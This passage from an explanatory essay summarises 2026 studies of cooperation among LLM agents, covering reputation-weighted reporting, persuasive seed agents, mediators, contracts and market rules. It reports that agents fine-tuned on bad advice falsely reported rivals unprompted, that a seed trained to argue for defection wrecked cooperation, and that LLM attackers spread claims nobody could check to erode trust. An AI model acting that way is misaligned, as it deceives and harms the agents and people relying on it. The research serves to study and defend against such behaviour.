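Members can watch one another and leave the penalties to the platform's operator. This would help an enforcer that can't see everything, just as members' reports helped the leaders of the Ugandan cooperatives. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested the idea in three simulations, in which agents advertised products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or fished from a shared lake.

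Each game had between 4 and 64 agents and lasted up to 15 rounds. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing from then on. Half of the agents were bad actors. In some games, the bad actors ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. In others, the researchers prompted them to win at all costs, and sometimes also to misuse the reports.

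At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the advertising and chatbot games, the badly trained agents falsely reported their rivals, though nobody had trained or told them to, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfishes also hurts the agent that reports it.

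The chatbot prompt may have encouraged false reports, because one sentence asked every agent to think about both its place on the leaderboard and reporting its opponent. But the good agents read the same sentence and filed a much smaller share of false reports. The problem also appeared in the advertising game, which did not have this sentence.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four remedies:

- **Checking.** A small language model reads the reported agent's last three rounds of actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
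- **Removing false reporters.** The platform also removes any agent whose report fails the check.
- **Reputation.** Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which rises with each valid report and falls with each false one. A check takes place only when the reputations of the agents reporting a target add up to at least 2/3.
- **Reputation with rising penalties.** Each false report lowers an agent's reputation more than a valid one raises it, and the penalty grows each time.

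With rising penalties, an agent that has filed v valid and f false reports has the following reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

One false report cuts an agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent needs six valid reports to recover. A second false report raises the total needed to 18. Under the simpler reputation rule, two valid reports always make up for one false report, so an agent could keep making false accusations indefinitely.

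The table shows how well each system removed violators while sparing innocent agents. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of scores cover the badly trained agents, and the last gives each system's worst score across all 12 combinations of game and bad actor.

| System | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
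| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checking | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Removing false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reputation with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked best when the bad agents had explicit prompts to abuse the reports, because each false report could then expose a bad agent. This method did worse than chance against the badly trained chatbots, since honest agents also make mistaken reports and the checking model makes errors. Reputation with rising penalties was the most consistent system, with the best score in 4 of the 12 combinations and the second best in 7. It also used less computing than checking every report in 8 of the 12, so it could help an overloaded enforcer.

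This system would not help against a dishonest central model, because that model decides which reports are valid, whereas any honeybee worker can police others without a judge. If the model rejected two true reports from the same agent, the agent's reputation would fall from 2/3 to 1/6. Under this system, the cheating host in the rebuilt town would have ruined the reputation of every agent that complained.

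### Persuading the others

A few agents can also influence a group without any power over it. An enforcer changes what an agent gains by cheating. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed "seed agents" among ordinary agents. The seed agents argued for cooperation but left the gains from cheating unchanged.

Two teams of five played ten rounds. Each round, the members of each team spoke in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate with the other team. If both teams cooperated, each gained 3 points, and if both defected, each lost 3. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. The stakes were three, five and ten times as high in rounds 5, 8 and 10, respectively. To make a seed, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on a larger model's arguments for cooperation.

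Teams with one seed and four ordinary agents cooperated in 62.2 percent of rounds, compared with 24.8 percent for teams without a seed. The seed's arguments probably account for only part of this 37-point rise. Cooperation reached 38 percent when the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, and 41 percent when an agent trained on general reasoning examples replaced the seed. By these comparisons, the arguments for cooperation added 21 to 24 points.

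Hsing and colleagues also replaced the seeds with ordinary agents once a team had settled into cooperating. This is the closest counterpart among AI agents to Flack's removal of the macaques.

| Seeds in a team of five | Cooperation | When seeds could not argue | Before seeds left | After seeds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 93% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 98% | 69% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 100% | 83% |

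Cooperation fell after the researchers removed the seeds, but it stayed far above the 24.8 percent rate in teams that had never had a seed. This comparison somewhat overstates the seeds' effect, because the researchers removed them only from teams that were already cooperating well. The remaining agents could also still see the result of the previous round. Cooperation lasted best in scenarios that gave agents a reason to cooperate, such as sharing vaccines in a pandemic, and worst when agents saw little more than the payoffs.

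The test with silent seeds doesn't cleanly separate the effect of arguing from that of voting. Three seeds are a majority of five and could have won every vote, yet cooperation was only 50 percent. Either the silent seeds often voted to defect, or the figure includes the votes of an opposing team without seeds.

Persuasion can reach many agents at once. In teams of 15, one seed raised cooperation from between 52 and 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. But in teams of five, its effect depended heavily on the scenario. It raised cooperation from 38 to 80 percent in a dispute over computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 percent in a trade war.

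A few seeds achieved much less when agents met in pairs. In another simulation, 100 agents moved around a grid and traded two resources that they needed to survive. Hsing and colleagues report that trained agents completed 91.5 percent of their trades, compared with 21.6 percent for untrained ones. But every agent in the successful population was trained, so this result doesn't show whether a few trained agents can influence the rest.

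Mixed populations are the better test. Ordinary agents completed 35 percent of trades with one another when there were no seeds, about the same when seeds made up 20 percent of the population, and 38 percent when seeds made up half. The effect was clearer late in the simulation, when the rate was 55 percent if half the population were seeds and 18 percent if there were none. A handful of seeds would therefore probably change little in a large population where agents deal with one partner at a time.

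A single bad agent can also do a lot of damage. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection, it lowered cooperation in a team of Llama agents from 62 to 13 percent. In *Social Priors* (2026), four agents could sustain a shared fishery on their own, but no group with one antisocial agent lasted the full 12 months. The antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while each of the others caught 10. Good arguments may be a weak defence against an agent that overfishes.

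### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. Tewolde and colleagues tested both with six models in four dilemmas. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate if both players delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns a player 2 points, while playing for oneself earns at most 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, which is the best reply. Delegating therefore never leaves a player worse off, and the mediator doesn't have to fine anyone.

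A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. A lone defector then keeps only 1 of its 3 points and would have done better by cooperating. A player facing a defector gets 2 points by cooperating but only 1 by defecting. Each player therefore does best to cooperate, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues had agents propose mediators and contracts and vote on which to use. They compared these with repeated play against the same partners and with play against changing partners whose past moves were visible. In the table, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common in the population.

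| Arrangement | Average score | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners with visible records | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not tested |
| Same partners repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition made things worse when there was no arrangement, but it led to almost full cooperation with repeated play, mediators or contracts. This partly answers Hendrycks's concern that competition favours selfish AI systems, because under these rules a selfish agent does best by cooperating.

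Weaker models had trouble with the arrangements. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it sometimes acted at random to "stay unpredictable" even after working out the best move. Contracts can also be unfair. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so it must have gained at other players' expense.

Showing agents their partners' past behaviour helped least. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and seeing more of a partner's history slightly lowered cooperation. Public ratings may therefore be a poor substitute for enforcement among these models.

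### A market with eight sets of rules

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared mediation with a wider range of alternatives, including a central regulator based on the one that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used against colluding firms. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. Each agent traded with seven to nine neighbours, and either side could take the other's goods and deliver nothing.

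The market ran for 200 rounds under each set of rules. After round 50, the researchers added four agents that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, so that cheats made up nearly half the market by the end. The table gives the points earned by the average honest agent.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
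| Mediator for any trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

If both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. The mediator was free to use, and agents used it for 58 percent of trades. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that their own results from the simulated town agree with this conclusion.

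The ranking is only suggestive, because each set of rules ran once, but peer punishment did so badly that chance probably isn't the whole explanation. Even before any cheats arrived, agents under peer punishment earned 41 percent less than agents with messages only. Ng and Shen attribute the failure to agents who left the punishing to others, but punishment that nobody used would not have lowered earnings. More likely, the agents punished one another too much or the threat of punishment discouraged trade. Agents' reluctance to file complaints is an equally weak explanation for the court's poor start.

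Contracts were the best arrangement in the study by Tewolde and colleagues but did worse than messages alone in this market. Agents had to negotiate and sign a contract for each trade, and they completed less than a quarter as many trades as with messages only. They also broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due. The penalty was 6 points regardless of the size of the trade, so an agent that held back three units and exchanged them elsewhere for goods worth 9 points could still gain. Contract penalties, like fines in a public goods game, need to grow with the amount at stake.

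Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with cheating agents that ran on a language model, under increasingly refined instructions. The strongest attack lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3 percent, but the crudest raised them by 14 percent, so variation between single runs may be as large as the damage.

The strongest attackers spread claims that nobody could check, for instance that an agent was saving its best offers for someone else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 percent. A mediator that guarantees agreed trades can't make two agents trust each other enough to agree to one.

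### What could back up a failed enforcer

Most of these alternatives still depend on a trusted party. The mediators and contracts were part of each experiment's software, so they always worked as specified. On a real platform, a dishonest host could alter a mediator's moves or refuse to collect a contract's penalties. But both agents would know in advance what the mediator was supposed to do, so deviations would be easier to notice than selective fines. Several organizations could also check the mediator's moves against a shared record, as they checked every action in the rebuilt town.

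A mediator with fixed rules would be useful where bribery is the main danger, because it has no discretion for a bribe to influence. Reports weighted by reputation could help an overloaded enforcer, but they are useless if the enforcer is absent or dishonest. Peer punishment needs no central party, but on present evidence it is the least promising backup for LLM agents, since it often destroyed more value than it protected.

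Cooperative seeds could keep a group cooperating for a while after it lost its enforcer, especially where everyone can hear them. They would have to be in place before the loss, and a dishonest host could silence them or add seeds of its own. Nobody has tested whether seeds help after an enforcer fails, or what happens to a market when its mediator suddenly stops working. By then, agents used to guaranteed trades might have become careless about whom they deal with.

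The simplest alternative to enforcers is for agents to stop dealing with cheats. In Ng and Shen's market, agents remembered how each partner had behaved. When they relied only on messages and these memories, honest agents' earnings fell by only 11 percent as cheats grew to nearly half the market. Letting agents change neighbours removed almost all of that loss. But this works only if agents can refuse to deal with whoever harms them. A free rider in a public goods game gets its share of the pool even if the others would rather exclude it, and an agent that takes all the fish from a shared lake leaves none for anyone else.
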